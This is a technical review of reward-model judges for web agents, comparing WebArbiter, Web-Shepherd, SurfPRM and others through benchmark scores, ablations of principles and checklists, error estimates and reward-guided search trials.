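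Pointwise and pairwise judges have different chance levels on best-of-N accuracy. A pairwise judge that guesses at random gets about 6%, while a pointwise judge that gives five actions random scores ranks the correct one first 20% of the time. On WorkArena, Web-Shepherd-3B has a pairwise accuracy of 50.00% and a best-of-N accuracy of 21.23%, almost exactly what random scores would produce. The 8-billion-parameter version is only slightly better, at 54.56% and 25.53%.

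### Web-Shepherd's much higher scores on its own benchmark

Web-Shepherd is probably not this bad, because it does very well on WebRewardBench. Kim and colleagues report step accuracy, the share of steps at which the correct action gets the highest of five scores. For a pointwise judge without ties, this equals best-of-N accuracy. They tested the judge with the benchmark's reference checklists and with checklists the judge wrote itself. The Mind2Web figures from WebRewardBench in this table are averages over Mind2Web's three parts, weighted by the number of steps.

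| Web-Shepherd-8B | Mind2Web | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| WebRewardBench, reference checklists | 84% of 707 steps | 95.7% of 69 steps |
| WebRewardBench, its own checklists | 77% of 707 steps | 94.2% of 69 steps |
| WebPRMBench | 73.7% of 707 steps | 43.9% of 201 steps |

The Mind2Web scores are fairly close, but the WebArena score falls by half. If the 201 WebArena steps include the original 69, and the judge still gets 94% of those right, then it gets only about 18% of the added steps right, slightly worse than random scores would.

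Poor checklists are one possible cause. Kim and colleagues list invented checklist items among Web-Shepherd's three most common sources of error. For example, the judge may assume that a site has filters when it has none. When GPT-4o rated checklists from 1 to 5, Web-Shepherd-8B's scored 3.91 and GPT-4o's own scored 4.16. Kim and colleagues also trained a model only to write checklists, and its checklists scored 4.21.

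Checklist quality also seems to matter more in unfamiliar subject areas. When Web-Shepherd-8B uses its own checklists, its score falls by 2 points on the part of Mind2Web with familiar sites and new tasks, and by 9 on the part with new subject areas. ServiceNow differs even more from the shops and airlines in the training data, so the checklists for WorkArena may be worse still, but nobody has measured this. On the WebArena steps in WebRewardBench, the difference is only 1.5 points. Unless the judge's checklists for the added steps are far worse, they can't explain a drop of 50 points.

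Tied scores could also lower the result, because on a strict reading of WebPRMBench's rules, a tie counts as a mistake. A judge that gives equal scores in 40% of comparisons and is right in five-sixths of the rest would have a pairwise accuracy of only 50%, the same as a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues do not say which checklists they gave Web-Shepherd, whether they took its scores from word probabilities or printed marks, or how they handled ties.

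In Kim and colleagues' test of scoring rules, using a single set of printed marks loses 19 points, and averaging five sets, which breaks many ties, recovers 16 of them. Ties can therefore lower a score substantially, but they should also lower the Mind2Web score, which barely changes. Ties could explain the WebArena result only if the judge gave identical marks much more often there, for example by marking every item "No" for all five actions.

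Web-Shepherd may also have learned to recognise how the data was made. In its training set, a language model wrote the reasons for the correct actions afterwards, using a screenshot of the result. The reasons for the wrong actions came from GPT-4o-mini and several Qwen models, which gave them before acting. In WebRewardBench, a model also added the reasons for the correct actions later, and the wrong actions come from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen models. A judge that had learned to detect hindsight, or the style of those models, would do well on all of WebRewardBench. It would do much worse on the newer parts of WebPRMBench, where the correct actions come from real agent runs and the wrong ones from a wider pool of models.

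This is conjecture, but it fits the scores better than explanations based on ties or checklists. It would also help explain why Web-Shepherd does as well on new subject areas within Mind2Web as on familiar sites, and why WebArbiter, which trained on the same data, falls from about 90% on Mind2Web to about 70% elsewhere. Removing the stated reasons from both actions and rerunning the same judges would test it directly.

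How a laboratory runs a judge can change its score a lot, even without any training. Zhang and colleagues report that prompted Qwen2.5-3B gets 15.42% on the WebArena steps, while Peng and colleagues got 35.82% with the same model on the same steps. The two groups nearly agree on Qwen2.5-7B, with 42.79% and 44.78%. The 20-point difference for the 3B model is a reason to be careful with any score that one group reports for another group's judge.

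### Better wrong answers in the training data

Peng and colleagues think WebArbiter's main weakness is its training pairs. Many of the wrong actions in these pairs are easy to spot without understanding the task. Some refer to an element number that does not exist on the page, and others are a different type of action from the correct one, such as typing instead of clicking. Only 24.19% of the pairs contrast two real page elements with the same type of action. On the other pairs, a judge can often succeed by checking element numbers or learning which types of action tend to be right.

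In a hand-checked sample of 100 of WebArbiter's training pairs, 30 of the actions labeled wrong were valid alternatives. If that share is typical, about 30% of the pairs trained the judge to reject reasonable actions.

SurfPRM keeps the same successful demonstrations and makes new wrong actions for them. It maps the elements of each website as a graph whose links show which elements contain others and which ones people used one after another. Six rules then pick a tempting but wrong element from the current page. Just over half of the final pairs come from a rule that looks for similar text in an unrelated place. On a film site, for example, the task might need the 2021 version of *Dune* while the wrong action opens the 1984 version. Another 41% come from a rule that picks an element further from the end of the task. The remaining rules pick nearby elements, repeat earlier actions, take later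 actions too soon or lead the agent in a circle.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, compared the two actions in each pair and wrote the justification for the judge to imitate. It had up to five attempts to match the label, and Peng and colleagues discarded a pair only if all five failed. This lenient filter removed 179 of 10,000 pairs, and a hand check of 100 pairs from the new data still found 12 valid actions labelled "wrong". But the share of pairs with two real elements and the same type of action rose to 74.60%.

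The researchers then trained six Qwen models on about 10,000 pairs from each dataset, without reinforcement learning, and tested them on the three environments outside Mind2Web. The middle columns of this table show average best-of-N accuracy in percent. The last column gives the results in steps, so that AssistantBench doesn't count for a third of the total.

| Base model | Prompted only | WebArbiter's pairs | SurfPRM's pairs | Extra steps correct with SurfPRM's pairs, out of 443 |
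|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.25 | 43.53 | 51.29 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.01 | 55.22 | 56.29 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.46 | 52.65 | 56.10 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.54 | 57.43 | 62.63 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.49 | 55.78 | 67.15 | 47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.99 | 64.62 | 68.28 | 23 |

SurfPRM's pairs are better than WebArbiter's for all six models, but the gain ranges from 4 steps to 47. For the two newest base models, WebArbiter's pairs add less than one point over prompting alone. Over three repeated evaluations, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 64.09% with WebArbiter's pairs (standard deviation about 1.0) and 68.01% with SurfPRM's (about 0.2), so chance in the judge's answers is unlikely to explain the difference.

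All of these judges still write weighted criteria, because Peng and colleagues kept WebArbiter's template, so the experiment is not evidence against using principles. It shows that two judges with the same format and the same demonstrations can differ by up to 11 points, a third of the gap between WebArbiter-7B and Web-Shepherd-8B, because of their training pairs. Some of that difference may come from the teacher, since GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than o3. SurfPRM also removes the agent's stated reasons from each action so the judge can't rely on their style.

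The effect of the share of well-matched pairs is less clear. With Qwen2.5-3B, Peng and colleagues raised that share in stages from 24% to 40%, 60% and 75%. Pairwise accuracy rose each time, but best-of-N fell from 43.53% to 39.01% before rising to 44.49% and 51.29%. They also made a dataset with 75.56% well-matched pairs but without the graph, choosing wrong elements only from the current page. The judge trained on it averaged 42.01%, slightly below the one trained on WebArbiter's pairs, but got more steps right in total, 206 compared with 198. The full method got 217 right. Matching the pairs seems to help somewhat, but less than choosing more tempting wrong elements.

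Qwen2.5-3B also learned more than shortcuts from WebArbiter's pairs. Peng and colleagues separately evaluated the test pairs in which both elements are real and both actions have the same type, so neither shortcut works. On those, training the model on WebArbiter's pairs raised best-of-N from 45.89% to 66.67%, and training it on SurfPRM's pairs raised best-of-N to 71.50%.

Better training pairs don't make up for a lack of reinforcement learning either. The complete WebArbiter-8B averages 70.85% on the same three environments, 8 points more than the SurfPRM judge with the same base model. Peng and colleagues compare their judges only with versions of WebArbiter trained without reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet reported what reinforcement learning on SurfPRM's pairs would add.

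### Predicting the next page instead of writing principles

A judge needs, among other things, a good idea of what each action will do. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests whether giving the judge predictions from a world model can replace written reasoning. A world model here is a model that predicts the state of a website after an action. The judge reads a prediction for each of two actions and names the better action, without writing principles, a checklist or an explanation.

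The researchers trained a world model to describe how the results of different actions differ. World models usually learn to reproduce the text of the next page, most of which is the same whichever action the agent takes. The researchers combined 2,839 recorded runs from WebArena and found 7,730 points where different runs had taken different actions from the same page. The world model, based on Qwen3-8B, describes what one of the actions will lead to. A second model, Qwen3-32B, reads only this description and picks which of two recorded pages is the real result. The world model earns a reward when the pick is right, so a vague description that fits both pages is rewarded only by luck. On new examples, its descriptions led to the right pick 80.8% of the time, compared with 70.2% for descriptions from WebWorld-8B, an existing model that predicts the full page.

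The researchers then gave these predictions to a Qwen2.5-7B judge and trained it on the WebPRM Collection to output only its answer. The judges in the first three rows below have the same base model, training pairs and labels, and differ only in the predictions. The figures are best-of-N accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
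| Answer only | 60.91 | 52.73 | 56.67 | 52.88 | 55.80 |
| Answer only, with WebWorld-8B's predictions | 73.20 | 65.60 | 67.41 | 64.32 | 67.63 |
| Answer only, with the new model's predictions | 89.39 | 69.15 | 70.00 | 62.26 | 72.70 |
| WebArbiter-7B, for comparison | 89.53 | 68.66 | 70.00 | 70.19 | 74.60 |

With the new predictions, the answer-only judge gains 17 points and comes within 2 points of WebArbiter. Its pairwise accuracy is slightly higher than WebArbiter's (89.36% compared with 89.19%). The two are practically equal on Mind2Web, WebArena and AssistantBench, and WebArbiter has a clear lead only on WorkArena, of 8 points. So a judge can reach nearly the same accuracy without writing principles or having reinforcement learning of its own, if it is given another model's predictions of what each action will do.

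This doesn't make principles redundant. WebArbiter gets its result with one model, while the answer-only judge needs a second model of similar size, trained separately with reinforcement learning. WebArbiter may also be predicting consequences in its written analysis, in which case both judges benefit from such predictions. The new world model was trained on runs from WebArena, so that environment isn't new to it. This matters less for the other environments, where the gains are also large.

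The baseline is a weaker point because the researchers took the first row from Zhang and colleagues and did not retrain that judge, so part of the gain could come from differences in setup. The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen2.5 judges that had no training, again using the published scores as the baseline. Predictions from the new world model raised the average from 42.78% to 54.65% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and from 26.76% to 42.96% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The larger judge's baseline looks sound, because Peng and colleagues got almost the same average for it on the three environments other than Mind2Web. For the smaller judge, they got an average of 37.25% on those environments, compared with 22.70% in the published scores. Measured from the higher baseline, the smaller judge's gain on those environments shrinks from about 21 points to 6.

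## Training or prompting the same judge with and without written criteria

WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd differ in too many ways for their scores to show how much written criteria help. A better test is to train or prompt the same model several times, changing only the criteria. Zhang and colleagues did this for principles, and Kim and colleagues for checklists. Principles help a great deal on unfamiliar websites, but on familiar ones a judge that writes plain narrative does better. Prompted models usually gain from good criteria from someone else, but the stronger ones gain almost nothing from criteria they write themselves.

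### WebArbiter with parts of its training removed

Zhang and colleagues started every version from Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on pairs of actions from Mind2Web sites. Four versions had reinforcement learning (RL), with a reward for the correct verdict:

- **RL alone** went straight into reinforcement learning.
- **RL with principles** did the same, but its prompt told it to write principles before the verdict.
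- **Narrative distillation, then RL** first learned to reproduce justifications in ordinary prose, with no principles.
- **Principle distillation, then RL** is the full WebArbiter, which first learned from o3's principle-based justifications.

Three more versions were trained without RL. One was trained only to name the better action, one stopped after principle distillation, and one had principle distillation followed by answer-only training. The figures are best-of-N accuracy in percent, and the last column excludes Mind2Web.

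| Training | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average of four | Average without Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted only | 39.18 | 42.79 | 53.33 | 35.85 | 42.78 | 43.99 |
| RL alone | 86.00 | 35.80 | 33.60 | 37.90 | 48.33 | 35.77 |
| RL with principles | 88.00 | 46.30 | 48.90 | 51.80 | 58.75 | 49.00 |
| Narrative distillation, then RL | 94.34 | 41.50 | 40.20 | 44.60 | 55.16 | 42.10 |
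| Principle distillation, then RL | 89.53 | 68.66 | 70.00 | 70.19 | 74.60 | 69.62 |
| Answer only | 60.91 | 52.73 | 56.67 | 52.88 | 55.80 | 54.09 |
| Principle distillation, no RL | 63.40 | 61.80 | 60.20 | 55.60 | 60.25 | 59.20 |
| Principle distillation, then answer only | 61.18 | 52.73 | 63.33 | 56.73 | 58.49 | 57.60 |

The full WebArbiter beats the narrative judge by 19 points on average across the four environments. The narrative judge does better on Mind2Web, where it gets 667 of 707 steps right against WebArbiter's 633. On the other three environments, WebArbiter averages 69.6% and the narrative judge 42.1%. The gap on those three is almost the same when every step counts equally, at 69% against 43%.

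On unfamiliar sites, the narrative judge does slightly worse than the same model without training and 12 points worse than the judge that writes no reasons. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that "Reasoning without principles is insufficient". Their results support this for new sites, but narrative reasoning worked well without principles on the sites the judge trained on.

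The four versions with RL form a two-by-two design, which shows how much of WebArbiter's advantage comes from principles and how much from distillation. These are the averages without Mind2Web:

| | No distillation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| No principles | 35.8 | 42.1 |
| Principles | 49.0 | 69.6 |

Principles add 13 points without distillation and almost 28 with it. Distillation adds only 6 points without principles and 21 with them. One likely reason is that a 7-billion-parameter model writes poor principles when only prompted, and much better ones after training on thousands written by o3. On Mind2Web, principles add 2 points without distillation but subtract 5 with it.

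### Reinforcement learning and unfamiliar sites

RL alone raises the judge's Mind2Web score from 39% to 86% but lowers its average elsewhere from 44% to 36%. The training data can't be the only cause of the drop, because answer-only training on the same collection raises that average to 54%, so something about RL on this data seems to cause it.

A plausible mechanism is that RL strengthens whatever leads to correct verdicts on the training pairs, including shortcuts like those Peng and colleagues described, such as checking whether an element number exists. These shortcuts stop working on other sites, with wrong actions from other models.

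Principles might limit the damage because a judge that has to name a standard, such as "the action should bring the agent nearer to its goal", and apply it to both actions practises reasoning that also works elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues similarly think the narrative judge picks an action because it looks plausible and then rationalises the choice. They infer this from the scores and do not measure how often it happens.

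The judge whose training stopped after principle distillation gives some support to this account. It averages 59.2% outside Mind2Web, and RL then raises it to 69.6%, a gain of 10 points, whereas RL lowers the untrained model's score on unfamiliar sites by 8. The narrative judge's score before RL is missing. If it scored about 55% after distillation and then fell to 42%, RL caused the drop and principles prevent it. If it was already at 42%, the narrative justifications it learned from caused the low score, and RL changed little.

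Principles help much less without RL. Zhang and colleagues trained another answer-only judge on the same 10,000 pairs they used for principle distillation. It averages 51.7% outside Mind2Web, 7.5 points below the judge with principles. Most of that difference comes from WorkArena, where it scores 39.6% and the judge with principles scores 55.6%. The answer-only judge trained on the full collection reaches 52.9% on WorkArena, so more data can close most of the gap there.

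The last row of the table tests whether a judge keeps the benefit of principles after it stops writing them. A judge given answer-only training after principle distillation averages 57.6% on unfamiliar sites, compared with 54.1% for one given answer-only training from the start. The two judges score the same on WebArena, and the whole difference comes from about ten steps in the other two environments, which is too few to tell whether the benefit lasts.

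### How reliable the ablation is

With so few test steps, some of these gaps could be luck. For WebArena, the standard error of the gap between WebArbiter and the narrative judge is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.687 \times 0.313 + 0.415 \times 0.585}{201}} \approx 0.048,$$

or about 5 points. The gap is 27 points, more than five times as large. The same calculation gives a gap of 26 points and an error of 5 for WorkArena, and a gap of 30 and an error of 12 for AssistantBench, where the evidence is much weaker. The narrative judge's lead on Mind2Web also looks real, at 4.8 points with an error of 1.4.

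This formula treats the steps as independent and the two judges as having seen different steps. The true error is larger to the extent that several steps come from the same task, but probably smaller because both judges saw the same steps. Neither correction is likely to remove a 27-point gap.

Sampling error does not include chance differences between training runs, however. Zhang and colleagues trained with fixed random seeds and report no spread across repeated runs. RL results can vary a lot from run to run, and a narrative judge that happened to train badly would look the same in this table as one with a bad format.

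Some of the published scores also don't fit the number of steps in the benchmarks. AssistantBench has 30 steps, so a single evaluation can only give multiples of 3.33%, but the three partly trained judges with RL score 33.6%, 48.9% and 40.2%. Averaging repeated evaluations could produce such figures, though 40.2% would require at least 14. The narrative judge's 41.5% on WebArena doesn't match any whole number of steps out of 201, and WebArbiter's 70.19% on WorkArena fits 146 steps out of 208, although the benchmark has 212. The nearest possible scores are all within about a point, so using them wouldn't change the ranking. But Zhang and colleagues may not have evaluated all the versions in the same way.

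The size of the advantage also depends on the measure. On WorkArena, WebArbiter's pairwise accuracy is only 3 points higher than the narrative judge's (82.09% against 79.10%), but its best-of-N score is 26 points higher. On the WorkArena steps each judge fails, WebArbiter gets an average of 2.4 of the four comparisons wrong and the narrative judge gets 1.5 wrong, so a similar number of mistakes makes the narrative judge fail many more steps. On WebArena the pairwise gap is 14 points, and WebArbiter clearly makes fewer mistakes.

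Zhang and colleagues also did not train a version with a checklist, so the ablation is not evidence that principles work better than checklists. Nor did they match the length of the justifications, and a longer justification gives a language model more computation before its verdict. If the narratives were shorter than WebArbiter's judgments, or left out facts about the page that those judgments mentioned when applying the principles, then length or content could account for part of the 28 points. Isolating the effect of format requires experiments that change the format but keep the content.

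### Checklists for prompted judges

Kim and colleagues tested checklists on models with no special training as judges. Without a checklist, each model rated how much an action helped on a scale from 1 to 5. With one, it gave each checklist item one of Web-Shepherd's three marks. In both cases, the researchers averaged the scores from five assessments of each action.

Their main measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The judge's scores put the five actions for a step in order, and the step earns 1 if the correct action comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Over $N$ steps,

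$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i},$$

which Kim and colleagues multiply by 100. Unlike best-of-N accuracy, MRR gives partial credit for a near miss. Random scores would average $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15)/5$, or about 45.7.

The researchers tried both reference and self-written checklists, as they did with Web-Shepherd. The table shows MRR for judges that read the page as text. The Mind2Web figures average its three parts, weighted by number of steps.

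| Judge | Test steps | No checklist | Reference checklist | Its own checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Mind2Web | 46.3 | 64.0 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WebArena | 34.4 | 60.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o | Mind2Web | 58.4 | 69.7 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | WebArena | 59.2 | 69.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | Mind2Web | 54.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | WebArena | 54.6 | 52.3 | 52.4 |

Reference checklists help in five of the six rows. The exception is Qwen-2.5-VL-72B on WebArena, where MRR falls from 54.6 to 52.3. This drop means little with only 69 steps, as Qwen ranks the correct action first in 21 of them instead of 22.

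GPT-4o-mini has the largest gain on WebArena, from 34.4 to 60.0, but its starting score is well below what random scoring would get. It ranks the correct action first on only 4 of the 69 steps. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the models that supplied the wrong actions, so it may have preferred its own suggestions. Tied ratings could also have lowered its score, depending on how the researchers ranked them. Some of the gain may come from removing one of these problems.

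Adding a checklist also changes the scoring, which can have a large effect by itself. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge without a checklist, its MRR on WebArena was 44.9 on a three-level scale ("helpful", "neutral", "not helpful") and 59.2 on the scale from 1 to 5. This difference of 14.3 points is larger than the 10.5 points GPT-4o gained from the reference checklist.

A finer scale does not explain the checklist's whole benefit, though. With GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also tried reference checklists without the "In Progress" mark. Averaged over the three parts of Mind2Web and WebArena, MRR was 43.7 with no checklist, 59.3 with only "Yes" and "No", and 63.3 with all three marks. Four yes/no items marked five times have 21 possible totals, as do five ratings from 1 to 5. So for a four-item list the two scales are about equally fine, yet most of the gain from the checklist remains.

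Only GPT-4o-mini benefits from writing its own checklist. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B do no better with their own checklists than with none, and GPT-4o does somewhat worse on WebArena. This suggests that marking sub-goals one at a time is not useful in itself, since GPT-4o would otherwise have gained something from its own list.

The reference checklists probably help by giving the judge information. For the 851 training tasks that annotators had performed, GPT-4o had the successful run as input when it wrote the checklist, so the list could reflect how the site works. If the reference checklists were written in a similar way, they give the judge a summary of the solution, whereas a judge that writes its own list before the first step has only the instruction and the starting address.

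With text-only input, checklists did not improve trajectory accuracy for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, although Kim and colleagues state that they did for all the prompted models. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the judge ranks the correct action first at every step. Qwen's fell from 5% to 0% on one part of Mind2Web and stayed the same on the other two parts and on WebArena.

The Web-Shepherd paper also tests this with training. It trains one Web-Shepherd-3B to score actions without a checklist, and another to mark the checklist without first writing a paragraph of feedback. It reports a substantial drop in performance in both cases. The second result shows that Web-Shepherd is partly a narrative judge, since it marks items better after explaining the situation in prose. The first model had no items to mark, so the scoring had to change along with the criteria, as it did for the prompted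 models.

### General and task-specific criteria in one judge

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, gave one judge both general and task-specific criteria and then removed each kind. Their system, AdaptRubric, uses up to ten screenshots from a finished run on a phone, computer or website to judge whether the agent completed the task. Because it judges whole runs, it is an outcome reward model, and its results are only indirect evidence about judging progress at single steps.

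The general criteria, which are close to principles, cover eight families of task, such as creating or editing something, deleting something, or sending a message. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them once, after studying 232 runs with known outcomes, and revised them where they led to wrong judgments. Each family has steps for checking the result, common pitfalls and special rules. For each new task, a model picks the family and then adds a very short checklist of its own, with at most two checks. Each added check must rest on an explicit phrase in the instruction, and the model can add none if it has nothing reliable.

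Xiong and colleagues tested the parts on 1,409 runs, about half of them successful, with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as the judge. They report accuracy and F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of runs judged successful that actually were, and recall $R$ is the share of successful runs that the judge recognised.

| Criteria | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| General and task-specific | 86.9 | 86.6 |
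| General only | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| Task-specific only | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| Neither | 81.5 | 80.7 |

Removing either the general or the specific criteria lowers F1 by 2.0 points, and removing both lowers it by 5.9. Starting from no criteria, adding either kind raises F1 by 3.9 points and adding the other raises it by another 2.0, so the two overlap a good deal. Removing both also lowers accuracy by 5.4 points, or about 76 runs, which is too many to be chance. The value of adding the second kind is less certain, because a difference of 2 points is about 28 runs, with a standard error of around 1.3 points if the errors are independent. These results give no reason to prefer general criteria to specific ones.

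A published example suggests why a judge might need both general criteria and a task-specific check. The task was to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note, but the agent typed it below the existing sentence. With only the general criteria, the judge called the run a success because the text was there. The specific check required the text to be at the top, but when given only that check, the judge misread the order of the lines and also called the run a success. With both, it got the answer right. The second error was in reading the note, since the judge already had the criterion it needed, and a single example can't show that the general criteria made it read more carefully.

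The ablation used only one judge model. ZeroGUI, an earlier and simpler system, uses a generic prompt and takes a majority of four votes. With the same judge model and the same limit of ten screenshots, its F1 is 84.8, about the same as the two partial versions of AdaptRubric and 1.8 points below the full version. The full AdaptRubric leads ZeroGUI by only 0.3 points with Qwen3-VL-235B and by 3.2 with Gemini 3 Flash, so the benefit varies between judge models.

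Half of the 232 runs that Claude studied came from AndroidWorld, which also supplies the benchmark's mobile tasks, so the general criteria may fit those tasks unusually well. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, AdaptRubric leads ZeroGUI by 6.7 points of F1 on mobile tasks. It also leads by 7.1 points on web tasks, and overlap with AndroidWorld can't explain that lead because none of the runs came from a web benchmark. On Windows and macOS, AdaptRubric is about 3 points behind ZeroGUI.

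### Self-written and filtered principles

GPT-4o did not gain from its own checklists, and research on principles found a closely similar result. Before developing SPCT, Liu and colleagues tested whether writing principles helps a model that hasn't been trained to write them. They used two sets of comparisons between ordinary model responses. Chat Hard contains difficult chat comparisons, and IFEval tests whether responses follow instructions. The figures are accuracy in percent.

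| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Self-written | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Self-written | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

The researchers had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each question, then filtered the principles by keeping those whose scores agreed with the correct answer. GPT-4o gains nothing from its unfiltered principles but gains 1.5 to 1.7 points from the filtered ones. Gemma-2-27B, the weaker judge, gains 4.9 points on Chat Hard from its own principles and 8.9 from the filtered ones, but little on IFEval.

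The filtered scores overstate how well a judge would do in real use, because the filter relies on the correct answers to the test questions, which a judge in real use wouldn't have. For example, if the better of two responses happens to be more detailed, a principle that rewards detail would pass the filter and then lead the judge to the right answer, even if detail has nothing to do with why the response is better. Even with this help, GPT-4o gains less than 2 points. Gemma has a second advantage, since the filtered principles came from a stronger model.

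Principles improve the accuracy of a judge trained to write them. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, the model that Liu and colleagues trained with SPCT, averages 69.9% over four sets of tests with principle generation and 67.5% without it. Adding eight judgments together raises these averages to 70.6% and 68.0%, so a single judgment with principles is more accurate than eight without them. Removing principle generation lowers accuracy on all four sets, by 1.6 to 4.0 points. Leaving out the RL stage lowers the average by less, 1.1 points.

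A drop of 2.4 points is much smaller than the 19-point gap between WebArbiter and its narrative version. One reason may be that DeepSeek-GRM-27B was trained on a broad mixture of mathematics, chat and instruction-following, while WebArbiter was trained on 50 websites and outperforms its narrative version only on other sites. If principles mainly keep a judge from overfitting to a narrow dataset, they should help less as the dataset gets broader. Training WebArbiter and its narrative version on more kinds of website would test this, but nobody has published such an experiment.

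## Trials in running agents

A judge that picks the right action more often on a fixed test should help an agent complete more tasks, but it is hard to predict how many more. Errors add up over a run. If an agent took the right action at 90% of its steps and could never recover from a mistake, it would complete a ten-step task only 35% of the time. Real agents recover from some mistakes, but a judge can only choose among the actions the agent proposes, and sometimes all of them are bad.

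Researchers have tried judges in running agents both in reward-guided search and in training, where the judge's scores become part of the agent's reward.

### Search with a checklist judge

Kim and colleagues tested reward-guided search on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected grading code. The tasks use a shop, the content management system behind a shop, GitLab, a map and a forum modelled on Reddit. The agents were GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-4o. At each step the judge chose among five proposed actions. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the number of tasks in parentheses.

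| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 23.64% (39) | 31.52% (52) |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% (26) | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.24% (40) | 26.67% (44) |
| Web-Shepherd-3B | 32.12% (53) | 36.97% (61) |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 34.55% (57) | 39.39% (65) |

GPT-4o-mini with Web-Shepherd-8B as its judge completes slightly more tasks than GPT-4o does on its own. Compared with no search, GPT-4o-mini completes 18 more tasks with the judge (a little over two standard errors), and GPT-4o completes 13 more (about one and a half standard errors).

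The second and third rows come closest to a controlled test of checklists in a running agent. The agent and the judge are the same model in both rows, and the checklist adds 14 completed tasks, or 8.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.4. Six of the 14 are in content management, where the agent goes from 5 of 35 tasks to 11. However, the checklist only brings the agent back to where it was without a judge. Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini judges so poorly that its choices lower the agent's score, which fits its very low score on the WebArena steps of WebRewardBench. The checklist may therefore have corrected a fault particular to this judge, and a better judge might gain less from one.

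A weak judge can also reduce a strong agent's performance. GPT-4o completes 52 tasks alone and 44 when GPT-4o-mini picks its actions with a checklist. Most of the loss is on GitLab, where it completes 13 tasks instead of 18.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether Web-Shepherd's written feedback is useful by itself. The agent proposed one action instead of choosing among five, and if Web-Shepherd scored it lower than the previous step, the agent read the feedback and revised the action. GPT-4o-mini completed 27.88% of tasks with feedback from the 8-billion-parameter judge and 26.67% with feedback from the smaller one, compared with 23.64% without revision. The larger gain is 7 tasks, less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the feedback helps the agent.

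The scores seem to follow progress within a run. In a sample of 30 successful and 30 failed searches, Web-Shepherd's score rose steadily in the successful runs and stayed fairly flat in the failed ones. Some of the rise is built into the method, because completed checklist items keep earning credit, but the judge has to recognise that they are complete. A developer could treat a flat score as a warning that the agent is stuck.

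A judge has to assess several candidates at every step, so cost matters too. Kim and colleagues estimate that Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. Many developers would have reason to prefer a small trained model even if a large prompted one judged just as well.

### WebArbiter's lead over Web-Shepherd

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of search with WebArbiter-7B, using a knockout tournament to choose among the five actions. They report success rates of 40.52% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 47.01% with GPT-4o. For Web-Shepherd-8B, they took the results for each site from Kim and colleagues and averaged them, which gives 34.34% and 40.65%. WebArbiter therefore leads by a little over 6 percentage points with each agent.

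These averages give every site equal weight, however many tasks it has. The percentages for individual sites imply that the two judges were not tested on the same set of tasks. WebArbiter's 37.78% on shopping, for example, is 17 of 45 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 46 gives that figure. The smallest task counts that fit all of WebArbiter's results are 45, 35, 19, 30 and 26, a total of 155. Web-Shepherd's results fit 46, 35, 21, 32 and 31, which add up to the full 165. The table below uses these counts to convert the published percentages into numbers of tasks.

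| Site | Web-Shepherd-8B, GPT-4o-mini | WebArbiter-7B, GPT-4o-mini | Web-Shepherd-8B, GPT-4o | WebArbiter-7B, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 12 of 46 | 17 of 45 | 14 of 46 | 20 of 45 |
| Content management | 16 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
| Forum | 5 of 21 | 7 of 19 | 10 of 21 | 10 of 19 |
| GitLab | 13 of 32 | 14 of 30 | 15 of 32 | 17 of 30 |
| Map | 11 of 31 | 10 of 26 | 11 of 31 | 10 of 26 |
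| **All** | **57 of 165 (34.5%)** | **63 of 155 (40.6%)** | **65 of 165 (39.4%)** | **72 of 155 (46.5%)** |

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the gap is 6.1 points. Its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.406 \times 0.594}{155} + \frac{0.345 \times 0.655}{165}} \approx 0.054,$$

or 5.4 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size. With GPT-4o the gap is 7.1 points and the error 5.5. WebArbiter leads with both agents, which makes pure luck somewhat less likely, but the agents worked on the same tasks, so the two results are not independent.

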